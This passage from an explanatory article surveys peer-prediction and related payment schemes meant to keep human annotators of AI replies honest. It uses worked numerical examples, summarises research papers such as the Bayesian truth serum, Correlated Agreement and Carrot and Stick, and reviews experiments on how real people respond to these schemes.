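| Ann says "bad" | $1.51 | $1.04 |

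If Ann thinks the reply is bad, an honest report earns her $1.33 on average and a lie earns $1.26. Compared with lying, saying "bad" earns her a little less when Ben says "good" but much more when he doesn't. She doesn't need to calculate any of this if she trusts the project to do it correctly and expects Ben to be honest.

Seven cents is a small margin, and the reward for effort is smaller still. An annotator who reads every reply averages $1.44, about two cents more than one who says "good" without reading. If reading a reply takes 20 cents' worth of time, the project has to multiply the scores by about 11 to make reading worthwhile, and Ben's answer can then change Ann's pay for one reply by $14. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each person against several others and paying the average, which reduces the role of luck. They also suggest multiplying the scores to outweigh a conflict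 of interest. For a $1 bribe to call a bad reply good, the project would need to multiply them by about 14.

The project's organizers must also know how common good replies are and how accurate annotators are, and annotators must believe the same figures. If the organizers wrongly assumed that half the replies were good, Ann would earn one amount for any match and a smaller amount for any mismatch. She would again be paid for agreeing, so she would go back to hiding the faults she noticed. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the figures from past ratings and letting people report relevant private knowledge before they see the item.

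They also show how to run the scheme on a fixed budget. Suppose the project scores Ann against Ben, Ben against Cara, and Cara against Ann. It can pay Ann her own score minus Ben's, Ben his minus Cara's, and Cara hers minus Ann's. The payments add up to zero before any base pay. Ann gains when Ben scores badly, as she would under a defeat bonus, but she can't lower his score by misreporting, because it depends only on his report and Cara's.

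If the project scores each annotator against the next one to report, the last annotator has no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. The second-to-last annotator then has nothing reliable to predict, and the problem can spread back to the first. The project can avoid this by scoring the last three annotators against each other in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all three are in.

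### Why one item and two people are not enough

Scoring forecasts doesn't stop people from agreeing to give the same answer. In the table above, Ann and Ben each earn $1.76 if they always say "good". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that every rule of this kind has the same flaw if it uses two people's reports on one item with two possible answers.

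If Ann has a given impression, Ben is more likely to share it. For honesty to earn her the most whichever impression she has, a match must pay more than a mismatch whichever answer Ben gives. Both mismatch payments are therefore smaller than the larger match payment. Honest annotators sometimes mismatch, so on average they earn less than the larger match payment. If both always give the answer that earns this payment, they get it every time, and neither gains by changing answers alone.

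To escape this result, a rule needs more people, a second question for each person, or more than one item. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the last two as the main ways later researchers also avoided having to know the figures in advance. The paper returns to the original method and uses a language model to supply the missing figures. The method scores a written review by how much it raises the probability the model gives to another reviewer's text. A second version subtracts what the model could have predicted from the abstract of the paper under review, so a reviewer earns little by paraphrasing it. This could suit reviewers who explain a fault in words, as KINA's do, but the guarantee holds only as far as the model's predictions are accurate.

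### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The project doesn't need to know how common good replies are. Someone who answers *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

where *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it, and *y*ⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer *j*. The first part is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a fine for a bad prediction, with a weight *α* that the project chooses.

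Honest answers earn more because people's impressions of a reply affect their predictions of what others will say. In the example where half the replies are good, annotators who think a reply is good predict that 68% of the others will call it good, while those who think it is bad predict that 32% will. Anyone who thinks the reply is good should therefore expect the crowd as a whole to underestimate the share of "good" answers.

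When a large crowd rates a good reply, 80% say "good", but the mean prediction is only 58.5%. Saying "good" scores ln(0.80 / 0.585), or 0.31, and saying "bad" scores −0.62. These scores swap when the reply is bad. Annotators don't know whether the reply is good or bad, but their impressions are right 80% of the time, so honest answers average 0.13 and lies average −0.43. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted and scores zero.

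Fines for imperfect predictions reduce what honest annotators keep. At a weight of 0.5, honest annotators average 0.06 in total, still more than the zero they would get if they all gave the same answer. At a weight of 1, the whole crowd's scores add up to zero, so the fines cancel the rewards and honest annotators earn no more than lazy ones.

The serum can also reward people who know better than the majority. Lu and colleagues give the familiar example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. Those who know the answer is no also know that others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% say yes and predict that 80% will, while the other 40% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. "No" is then more common than people predicted, so it scores 0.53 and "yes" scores −0.23. If people were paid for agreeing with each other, the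 well-informed minority would have earned less. The serum is therefore one of the few defences against shared misconceptions that mislead a panel of experts, although it depends on the minority knowing that they are in the minority.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that Prelec's guarantee requires the number of people answering each item to grow without limit, but a data project seldom pays for more than a handful. A later version works with small groups, but it gives the highest possible reward to people who all give the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for predictions complicates the task and that people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities".

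The peer truth serum, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as a generalisation of pay for agreement, drops the predictions. It divides a $1 reward for matching by the answer's frequency. When 90% of replies are good, 74% of honest reports say "good", so a match on "good" pays $1.35 and a match on "bad" pays $3.85. Someone who thinks a reply is bad now averages $1.48 by saying so and 83 cents by hiding it. If everyone always says "good", the answer's frequency rises to 100% and each report earns $1, less than the $1.17 that honest annotators average. The project must keep updating the frequencies from many reports. If it fixed them in advance, everyone could say "bad" and collect $3.85 each time.

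### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Annotators usually judge many items, so a project can compare two people's answers on different items to estimate how often they would agree without reading them. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses this comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben both judge one reply, Ann alone judges a second, and Ben alone judges a third. Each earns $1 if they agree on the shared reply and loses $1 if Ann's answer on the second matches Ben's on the third.

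| What Ann and Ben do | Agree on the shared reply | Agree on unrelated replies | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| One is honest, the other reports the opposite | 32% | 50% | −$0.18 |
| Both report the opposite | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |

Ann and Ben gain nothing by always saying "good", because their ratings then match as often on unrelated replies as on the same reply. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof holds even if annotators differ in skill and the project doesn't know how skilled each one is.

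The proof assumes that there are two possible answers, that annotators are right more than half the time, and that they can't tell the items apart before studying them. The project also has to hide which replies will count as shared. If Ann and Ben knew, they could both say "good" on the shared reply and then give opposite answers on the unrelated ones, which would earn them $1 each time. The project can prevent this by drawing the items at random after the reports are in.

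Honest pay also shrinks when one answer is rare. For accuracy *a* and a share *h* of good replies, the average is

2(2*a* − 1)² × *h*(1 − *h*)

This gives 18 cents when half the replies are good, 6.5 cents when 90% are, and 0.7 cents when 99% are. To cover 20 cents' worth of reading time, the project would have to raise the $1 stake to $1.11, $3.09 and $28 in those three cases. The rule therefore suits balanced questions much better than a search for rare harmful replies.

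Two other equilibria remain. If everybody else says "good" without reading, Ann's careful report matches theirs no more often on shared replies than on unrelated ones, so she earns nothing for her effort and may as well join them. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as honest people do. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this second equilibrium unnatural and unlikely. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, note that no rule can distinguish it from honesty from the reports alone. Knowing one more fact, such as which answer should be more common, is enough. That fact doesn't help in the example, where good and bad replies are equally common, but a few replies with known answers would.

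Feng and colleagues also question an assumption most of these proofs share, that each person picks one way of answering and keeps to it. Real annotators try things and repeat what paid. Feng and colleagues study one family of learners, who choose according to the total each approach has earned so far, and prove that two such people under this payment rule end up either both honest or both reversing their answers. They also prove that no payment rule of this type can guarantee that outcome for every learner who avoids regret, meaning one who does about as well over time as the best fixed approach would have done. Two learners who avoid regret could still settle on a sequence of answers unrelated to the items.

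### More than two answers

With a scale of grades, near misses cause trouble. Suppose annotators choose between "poor", "fair" and "good", and honest annotators give these grades 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Ann says "poor" and Ben says "fair" about the same reply 12% of the time. On unrelated replies that would happen 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the pairing is 3 percentage points more common than chance. Shnayder and colleagues collect these differences in what they call the Delta matrix:

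Δ(*i*, *j*) = Pr(Ann sees *i* and Ben sees *j*) − Pr(Ann sees *i*) × Pr(Ben sees *j*)

For this invented example it is:

| | Ben: poor | Ben: fair | Ben: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: poor | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Ann: fair | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Ann: good | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

If the project pays only for exact matches, honest annotators earn the sum of the diagonal, 26 cents. If both write "poor" whenever they think "fair", they also get paid when one thinks "poor" and the other thinks "fair". This raises their earnings to 32 cents, so the rule pays them more for withholding information.

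The problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another, covering 104 questions. Paying for exact matches is safe only if every pair of unequal grades occurs less often than it would by chance. That held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two reports as matching whenever the table entry for that pair is positive, then subtracts matches on unrelated items as before. Honest annotators now earn 32 cents, the sum of all the positive entries, and no other combination of strategies can earn more because the remaining entries only reduce the total. Someone who always gives the same grade earns zero on average, whatever the other person does, because each row and column adds up to zero. The project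 needs to know only which entries are positive, so annotators can differ in skill as long as the signs stay the same.

The researchers call this guarantee "informed truthfulness". Honesty pays at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than reporting without looking, but some inaccurate reports may pay equally well. In the example, "poor" and "fair" have the same pattern of signs, so Ann loses nothing by writing one when she means the other. About half of the course questions had grades that the rule couldn't separate. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can do better using only the signs, and that for some patterns even knowing the exact table wouldn't help.

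A project that doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. It splits the items in half and uses each half to estimate the signs for the other, so nobody's report on an item affects the signs used to score that item. In the researchers' bound, the number of items required grows with the cube of the number of grades, so going from two grades to five multiplies it by about 16.

### When annotators agree on the wrong thing

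All these rules pay for agreement beyond chance, and annotators can reach it by basing their answers on any feature they can all see. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that students might grade essays by their length.

Suppose half the replies in the example are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If Ann and Ben both call long replies good and short ones bad, they agree on every shared reply and on half of the unrelated ones. They each earn 50 cents, compared with 18 cents for honest work, and spend no time reading. Honesty is still an equilibrium, since someone who judges by length alone while everyone else is honest earns nothing, but it is no longer the best-paid one. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that annotators can look only at what the project asked about.

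Judging replies by length also produces worse data than always answering "good". A project can easily notice an annotator who gives the same answer every time, but judgments based on length vary from item to item and agree across annotators, as careful judgments would. A reward model trained on them would learn to prefer long replies.

### What a few known answers can do

When a project can find out the truth for some items, Lehmann recommends comparing reports with the truth instead of with other reports. Honesty then pays best whatever other contributors do, even if the project checks only occasionally. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse a simple version in which the project, with some probability, checks a report against a trusted evaluation and pays for agreement, and otherwise pays a flat amount.

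In the example with equal numbers of good and bad replies, a careful annotator is right on 80% of the known items and a lazy one on 50%. If the project checks 5% of replies and reading costs 20 cents' worth of time, the bonus for each correct answer has to exceed

$0.20 / (0.05 × 0.30) = $13.33

Over 100 replies with five checks, a careful annotator earns an average of $53 in bonuses and a lazy one $33. The $20 difference just covers the extra work. If only one of the 100 replies is checked, the bonus for passing a check rises to $67. The average cost per reply stays at 53 cents, but each annotator's pay depends more on luck. A fifth of the careful annotators get no bonus, and half of the lazy ones get $67.

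The trusted evaluation can contain mistakes, as long as they are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a careful annotator matches the expert on 74% of the checks, and the required bonus rises from $13.33 to $16.67.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale that incentives require, and proposed supporting their own rule with trusted people instead. If Ann's partner is sometimes a trusted annotator, she gains by reading carefully even when everyone else is lazy. They prove that any nonzero share of trusted partners removes the lazy equilibrium, even if the project doesn't know who the trusted people are.

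In the proof, the project can make the stakes as large as necessary, which hides most of the cost. If 5% of partners always know the right answer and everyone else is lazy, careful work gains Ann 0.05 × 0.30 of the stake, so the stake must exceed $13.33, the same figure as for a simple check. But the project then pays at that rate on every shared reply, so once everyone is honest, it pays an average of $2.48 per reply instead of 53 cents.

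A shared shortcut is even harder to remove. Suppose all the other annotators except the trusted ones judge replies by length. If Ann does too, she earns half the stake whenever she is paired with an annotator who judges by length. If she reads carefully, she earns nothing with those partners and 0.30 of the stake with a trusted one. Reading can pay better only if more than 62.5% of her partners are trusted, and a project with that many trusted annotators has little need for her. With simple checks, the other annotators' habits don't affect her pay, and judging by length earns no more than guessing as long as the known items include good short replies and bad long ones.

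These figures are consistent with the subtitle of Gao and colleagues' paper, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Gao and colleagues show that the simple scheme gives stronger guarantees with less checking than a large set of peer-prediction rules. A project that can establish the truth for even a small share of its items should usually start with checks. It can also use the checked items to estimate the figures that Miller's method needs, or to find out whether annotators are reversing their answers.

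The items with known answers have to look like ordinary ones, as planted questions do for reviewers. This is hard to arrange because the answers a project can most easily verify are those to easy items. For the hardest questions, the only trusted answer may come from the writer who stands to gain from it.

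## Keeping preference comparisons honest

Most preference comparisons have no single correct answer, since one careful person may prefer a short reply and another a thorough one. In those cases, an annotator can "defeat" a colleague only by outvoting or overruling them, and no validity check can establish which of them should have won.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the usual training methods reduce everyone's preferences to one score per reply, as if annotators were interchangeable. If annotators disagree, training a reward model amounts to combining their votes, so a payment rule that changes how people answer also changes whose tastes the model learns.

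### What three pay rules reward

When a project collects preferences, paying annotators to match the majority rewards them for guessing what others will say. Suppose 70% of people prefer concise replies, and annotators know this. The project asks six people about each pair of replies and pays a bonus to anyone who matches the majority of the other five. If the others answer honestly, someone who prefers thorough replies earns the bonus 16% of the time by saying so and 84% of the time by choosing the concise reply. If everyone answers to earn the bonus, the project records a 70:30 split as unanimous. *QuALITY* also paid its untimed readers for matching the majority, but its questions had answers that a careful reader could find in the text.

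A project could instead pay a reviewer to overturn a colleague's label. Suppose the reviewer earns $1 if a third person agrees with the challenge and loses nothing otherwise, so the reviewer can safely challenge every label. If people's preferences between two replies are split 60:40, the third person will disagree with the first annotator 48% of the time. The project will then pay an average of 48 cents per challenge, even though the original label wasn't wrong. If 90% of people prefer the same reply, the average is 18 cents, so the rule pays reviewers most where preferences are most divided.

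Fining the reviewer $1 for a failed challenge stops the indiscriminate disputes, but it brings back the problem with majority pay. The reviewer now challenges only labels that most people would reject, which are the 40% that reflect the minority taste. The third person overturns 60% of those, so the recorded split shifts from 60:40 to 84:16, even though everyone who was asked for a preference gave it honestly.

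A project that pays writers when a judge prefers their reply to a rival's is rewarding whatever pleases the judge. Suppose a win is worth $5. Checking the facts takes 20 minutes and raises a writer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, because the judge seldom notices errors. Adding two paragraphs takes two minutes and raises the chance from 50% to 60%. Padding therefore adds twice as much to the writer's expected pay for a tenth of the work. In the first debate study by Parrish and colleagues, judges favoured longer arguments. If both writers pad their replies, each is back to a 50% chance, and the project has no concise replies to compare.

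### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment rule for comparisons that needs no answer key and only one comparison from each person. It adapts Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which relies on unrelated items. Comparisons of the same few replies are related, so the new rule uses the connection between them.

Take three replies to the same request, A, B and C. Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Each answer counts as +1 if the person prefers the reply named first and −1 otherwise. Ann's pay in dollars is

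(Ann × Ben) − (Ann × Cara)

She gets a bonus for matching Ben and a penalty for matching Cara:

| Ben prefers | Cara prefers | Ann's pay if she says A | Ann's pay if she says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | $2 | −$2 |
| C to B | C to A | $0 | $0 |
| B to C | A to C | $0 | $0 |
| B to C | C to A | −$2 | $2 |

In the top row, Ben and Cara's answers together rank the replies A, C, B, so Ann earns money by agreeing that A is better than B. The bottom row gives the opposite order. In the middle rows, C is either the best reply or the worst, which doesn't show how A compares with B.

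The method assumes that preferences follow a consistent order, in a sense called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, then A must beat B more often than it beats C, and more often than C beats B:

Pr(A beats B) > max[Pr(A beats C), Pr(C beats B)]

Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that all replies look equally likely to win before anyone has read them, and that everyone's answers reflect the same underlying ranking, with some noise.

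Suppose the best of the three replies beats the worst 90% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst, or loses to the best, 70% of the time. If Ann prefers A, then A is probably good and B probably bad, so C should tend to beat B and lose to A. Averaged over the six possible orders, Ben's answer matches Ann's honest answer 58% of the time and Cara's matches it 42% of the time. Ann therefore earns an average of

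$2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = $0.32

by being honest and loses 32 cents by lying. She wins $2 on 29% of her honest answers and loses $2 on 13%. A project that can't fine people can add $2 to every payment.

If everyone ignores the replies and always picks the one named first, the bonus and the penalty cancel and nobody earns anything. If everyone is honest most of the time, each person gains by being honest all the time, so partial honesty doesn't last. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, the only one that pays as well as honesty is the one where everyone reports the opposite of what they think. People following different strategies might earn more, but Chen, Feng and Yu expect this to require too much coordination to arise naturally.

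The ordering assumption can fail even when people agree on which reply is best. They may easily compare two versions of the same reply when one has an obvious mistake, but struggle to compare two replies that take different approaches. *Carrot and Stick* gives an example in which each reply beats the next one down 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. On average, Ann then loses 21 cents by being honest and gains 21 cents by lying.

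### Sushi rankings and music fans

Chen, Feng and Yu tried the formula on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They began with 249 women of similar age and background, to keep differences in taste small. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random, calculated her payment, and averaged the results of 100 draws. The women's real rankings earned an average of 0.137 on the scale from −2 to 2, and 76% of the women had a positive average payment. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin flips, only about half had a positive average.

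The result didn't depend on choosing similar people. Across all 5,000 people in the survey, the average was 0.138 and 78.5% came out ahead. The ordering assumption held only partly. In the group of 249, majority preferences never formed a cycle, but only 69% of the sets of three met the stronger condition.

The second dataset, from the music website Last.fm, was used to test a related rule for social networks instead of comparisons. Each user said whether they listened to an artist, earned a bonus for matching a friend's answer and paid a penalty for matching a stranger's. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of the 1,892 users listened to, honest answers earned an average of 0.37 and random ones close to zero. For the Beatles, honest answers earned only 0.137, and the rule worked less well for less popular artists.

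No contributor to either dataset received these payments. The tests show that sincere answers would have earned more than random ones, but not that the money would have made anyone more sincere. They also don't cover the most tempting lie, reporting the popular choice instead of one's own.

### What happens to minority tastes

Annotators can earn more by misreporting their preferences when they know that their tastes are unusual. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two replies and 20% always prefer the longer. Ann belongs to the minority and has to compare the shortest reply, A, with the longest, B. Ben and Cara are drawn from the whole group, and a third reply, C, is of medium length. Ann loses an average of $1.20 if she honestly chooses B, but gains $1.20 on average if she pretends to prefer A.

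The proof rules out this case by assuming that everyone's answers come from the same distribution. If Ann has no idea that her taste is rare, honesty still looks best to her, because her own preference is her best evidence of what others prefer. But she can learn from her pay that her taste is rare, and she will then have a reason to lie or leave. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem, giving the example of early and late adopters of new phones, who may want opposite things. They consider the assumption reasonable for judging the quality of language models' replies but not for political opinions.

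The sushi data gives a rough idea of how many people would be affected. In the full survey, 21.5% of people earned nothing or lost money by reporting their real tastes. Much of this is noise from using only 100 draws per person. Even if everyone had the same expected pay, chance would have left about 15% at or below zero. The rest may be people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

A project could score annotators only against people with similar tastes, as the Last.fm rule does with friends. The project would have to group people without using the answers it pays for, or they could choose their group by lying. Small groups would also leave few people to compare each annotator with.

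### When several people rank the same replies

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers and a fourth author, uses a simpler rule. Each annotator ranks several replies, then gains a point for each pair of replies that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair that the peer puts in the opposite order.

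This scheme pays annotators for agreeing, which can lead them to hide a rare fault because "good" is the safer guess. Comparisons avoid this problem if each reply is equally likely to win before anyone reads it. Neither answer is then the safer guess, and Ann's preference for one reply makes it more likely that a peer will prefer it too. In the example with three replies, a peer who judges the same pair agrees with her honest answer 66% of the time.

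The guarantee covers more than average pay. If the other annotators are honest, honest ranking gives an annotator at least as good a chance as any other report of reaching any given total, such as the one needed to be hired again. Annotators may differ in accuracy, but they must be judging the same underlying order. The rule also requires at least two people to compare the same pair, which the 2024 version doesn't.

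Annotators could still agree to all submit the same ranking, such as the order in which the replies appear. Chen and colleagues propose shuffling the replies separately for each annotator and rewording them, so that "the first reply" no longer refers to the same reply for everyone. If annotators can then judge only by quality, no strategy earns them more than ranking honestly.

Shuffling doesn't hide the length of a reply, so annotators who all rank by length still earn the maximum score. In the example with three replies, annotators would each earn an average of 67 cents under the 2024 rule by choosing the longer reply, about twice what they would earn by reading honestly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism works less well when people can coordinate on a feature other than quality.

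They also tested the rule on the sushi rankings. The more a person's ranking was scrambled, the lower their average score. But unlike in simulations that met the assumptions, real rankings didn't beat random ones at every pay threshold.

### Annotators who want to change the model

These payment rules assume that annotators care only about money. Chen, Feng and Yu explicitly do not consider annotators who want to reduce someone else's pay or distort the final ranking. In the example with three replies, a lie costs Ann 64 cents on average, the difference between gaining and losing 32 cents. If changing that label is worth more than that to her, she will lie anyway.

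Under standard training, annotators can help their favorite reply win by misreporting their other preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when a reward model has no information about why annotators differ, training in effect uses the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose five annotators compare every pair of three reply styles. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Style A wins eight of its ten comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B falsely say that C is better than A, A wins only six and B comes first.

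An annotator can also exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that could apply to two qualities such as brevity and warmth. Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. One style of reply scores 0.5 on both, while the other scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. The balanced style has a higher total value for the two of them (1.0 against 0.75), so training on honest comparisons selects it. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the balanced style's total falls to 0.5, below the other style's 0.75, and training selects the other style. Ann's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero.

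Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single annotator who misreports their preferences can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, but with *k* annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the average benefit that the best model would provide. For 100 annotators, that is 1%. The proof draws on a classic result about voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and in some cases both approaches are terrible for nearly everyone. Typical cases may be much better than this limit.

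The method gets around the limit by adding assumptions. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each quality, then takes the median weight for each quality. If five people give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the person at 5 can't raise it by claiming 50. The method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

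The remaining gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* the number of comparisons per annotator. The loss compared with the best model has an upper limit that grows with

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second term, a project needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

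The method also assumes that developers can train a model with any mix of qualities, but no reply can be both very brief and very thorough. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 60 people give a quality a weight of 1 and 40 give it −3, the average is −0.6 but the median is 1, so training pushes the model towards a quality that does more harm than good overall. The guarantee relies on the median settling near the average as the group grows, which doesn't happen when tastes are this lopsided. Kleine Buening and colleagues haven't tested the method on real annotators.

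Another solution is to make people pay for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses payments to make honesty the best strategy for groups that share a model, and tests these payments with simulated groups. A common rule of this kind charges each participant for the loss their report causes to others. Ann's exaggeration would reduce Ben's payoff by 0.5, so the charge would leave her with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she gets by being honest. This might suit companies that commission a model together, but few annotators would accept a job that charges them for their opinions.

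A project that works with the same annotators for a long time can instead adjust how much each person's feedback counts. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan propose a method that learns who is most accurate and adjusts annotators' weights over time so that honest feedback is in their interest. However, "most accurate" has a clear meaning only if the questions have right answers.

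### Checks with known answers and repeated questions

Some comparisons are so lopsided that almost everyone agrees on them, so they can serve as questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to select them. On most of six datasets, the model's choices matched the human labels more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. The project mixes these comparisons in with the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on them.

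In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, those who got every hidden check right were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed any. This gap was wider than the one for obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". The experiment shows that hidden checks help identify careful people, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful, because all the annotators could earn it.

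Annotators who know about a pass mark can relax until they only just reach it, so a pass-or-fail bonus is an inefficient incentive. By the formula that Liu and colleagues derive, raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 narrows the gap between the project's result and the one it could get by observing effort directly by a factor of only about 2.4. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that pay in proportion to the share of checks passed does better, because four times as many checks reduce the gap to about a quarter.

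*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a similar idea to a chatbot's ordinary users. It shows them replies from two models, one known to be better than the other, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's replies. But some of those users may just like the weaker model's style.

Checking annotators against known answers does little to stop those who want to steer the model. They can answer the obvious comparisons correctly and lie about the contested ones, where their votes matter most. If a reward model chooses the checks, they may also reward annotators for matching its biases, such as a bias toward long replies. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's choices.

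Having an expert recheck ordinary comparisons isn't a practical alternative, because even careful annotators often disagree with experts. For three of the four datasets examined in *How Humans Help LLMs*, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 rechecked comparisons per annotator. The paper proposes showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether their answers match, which doesn't penalise unusual tastes.

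Suppose a careful annotator agrees with the expert 70% of the time and with their own earlier answer 95% of the time. Someone who flips a coin on a fifth of the comparisons would agree with the expert 66% of the time and with themselves 86% of the time. To tell them apart with a 10% chance of error either way, a project would need almost 900 expert checks but only about 65 repeated comparisons. Repeated comparisons can expose random answering, but they can't detect someone who always picks the longer reply or always lies in the same direction, because that person's answers are consistent.

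## How peer prediction fares with real people and AI assistance

Only a few experiments have actually paid people by peer prediction, and their results are mixed.

### A Halloween game on Mechanical Turk

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, had nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers play children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round, the children visit one of two kinds of house without knowing which. One kind gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give out gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, which stands for an annotator's private impression. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them according to their answers. A child who gets M&M's should raise their estimate of the chance that another child also got them from 45% to 59%.

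Groups of three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see the payment table and a summary of the others' past answers, but they couldn't talk. The instructions said that claiming either sweet was acceptable. Workers earned $1 for taking part plus their average payment per round.

The researchers tried four payment tables. Honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Payment table | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | How the games ended |
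|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, most for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% all said "M&M's", about 5% honest |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all said "gummy bears", under 4% honest |
| One player gains by breaking a unanimous answer | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% settled on a three-to-one split, none honest |
| Unanimous answers pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% unanimous, none honest |

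Other workers played alone and earned 90 cents a round whatever they said, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Only 15% to 20% of players did so under the first, third and fourth tables.

The last two tables removed the reward for unanimous answers, which stopped most groups from agreeing on a single answer but didn't make them honest. Under the third table, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what paid best. Under the fourth, about a quarter ended up always saying "M&M's", and players averaged 57 cents a round, more than honesty would have earned.

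Gao and colleagues point out that answering honestly took their players no effort, whereas annotators on flat pay can save time by not reading. The flat-pay players also saw nobody else's answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. Fixed groups with a visible history find it unusually easy to coordinate, but a data project can change annotators' partners and hide their answers. The game shows that people readily exploit peer prediction when they can see how, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary annotation.

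### Evidence on later rules

The game used a rule by Jurca and Faltings that extends Miller's method and scores one item at a time. It didn't test the rules that subtract agreement on unrelated items, or either of the truth serums. Under those rules, always giving the same answer earns nothing, or at least less than honesty. The third and fourth tables still suggest that removing the reward for unanimous answers may not be enough.

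Most trials of the Bayesian truth serum can't show whether its formula works. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, found that researchers usually told people that honesty would maximise their pay and didn't explain the scoring. That claim is true only if everyone else is honest too, but it is effective. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 77% of their earnings. Those who were also told that honesty would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% given by people who really had to donate. A project could make the same claim without using the serum, although people might stop believing it.

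In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who saw their scores but heard nothing about honesty claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. But when Frank and colleagues added running scores to the statement about honesty, they found little further effect. The peer truth serum slightly improved the data in a university class and in a survey of online workers.

The best evidence on effort comes from peer betting, in which people in effect bet on how common an answer will be. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could draw a marble from that box as a clue if they first did an unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. People who bet on the true answer did the most unpaid tasks, those who bet on their peers did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. This shows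 that peer-based pay can motivate more effort than flat pay when information takes work to obtain, a result the Halloween game could not have shown.

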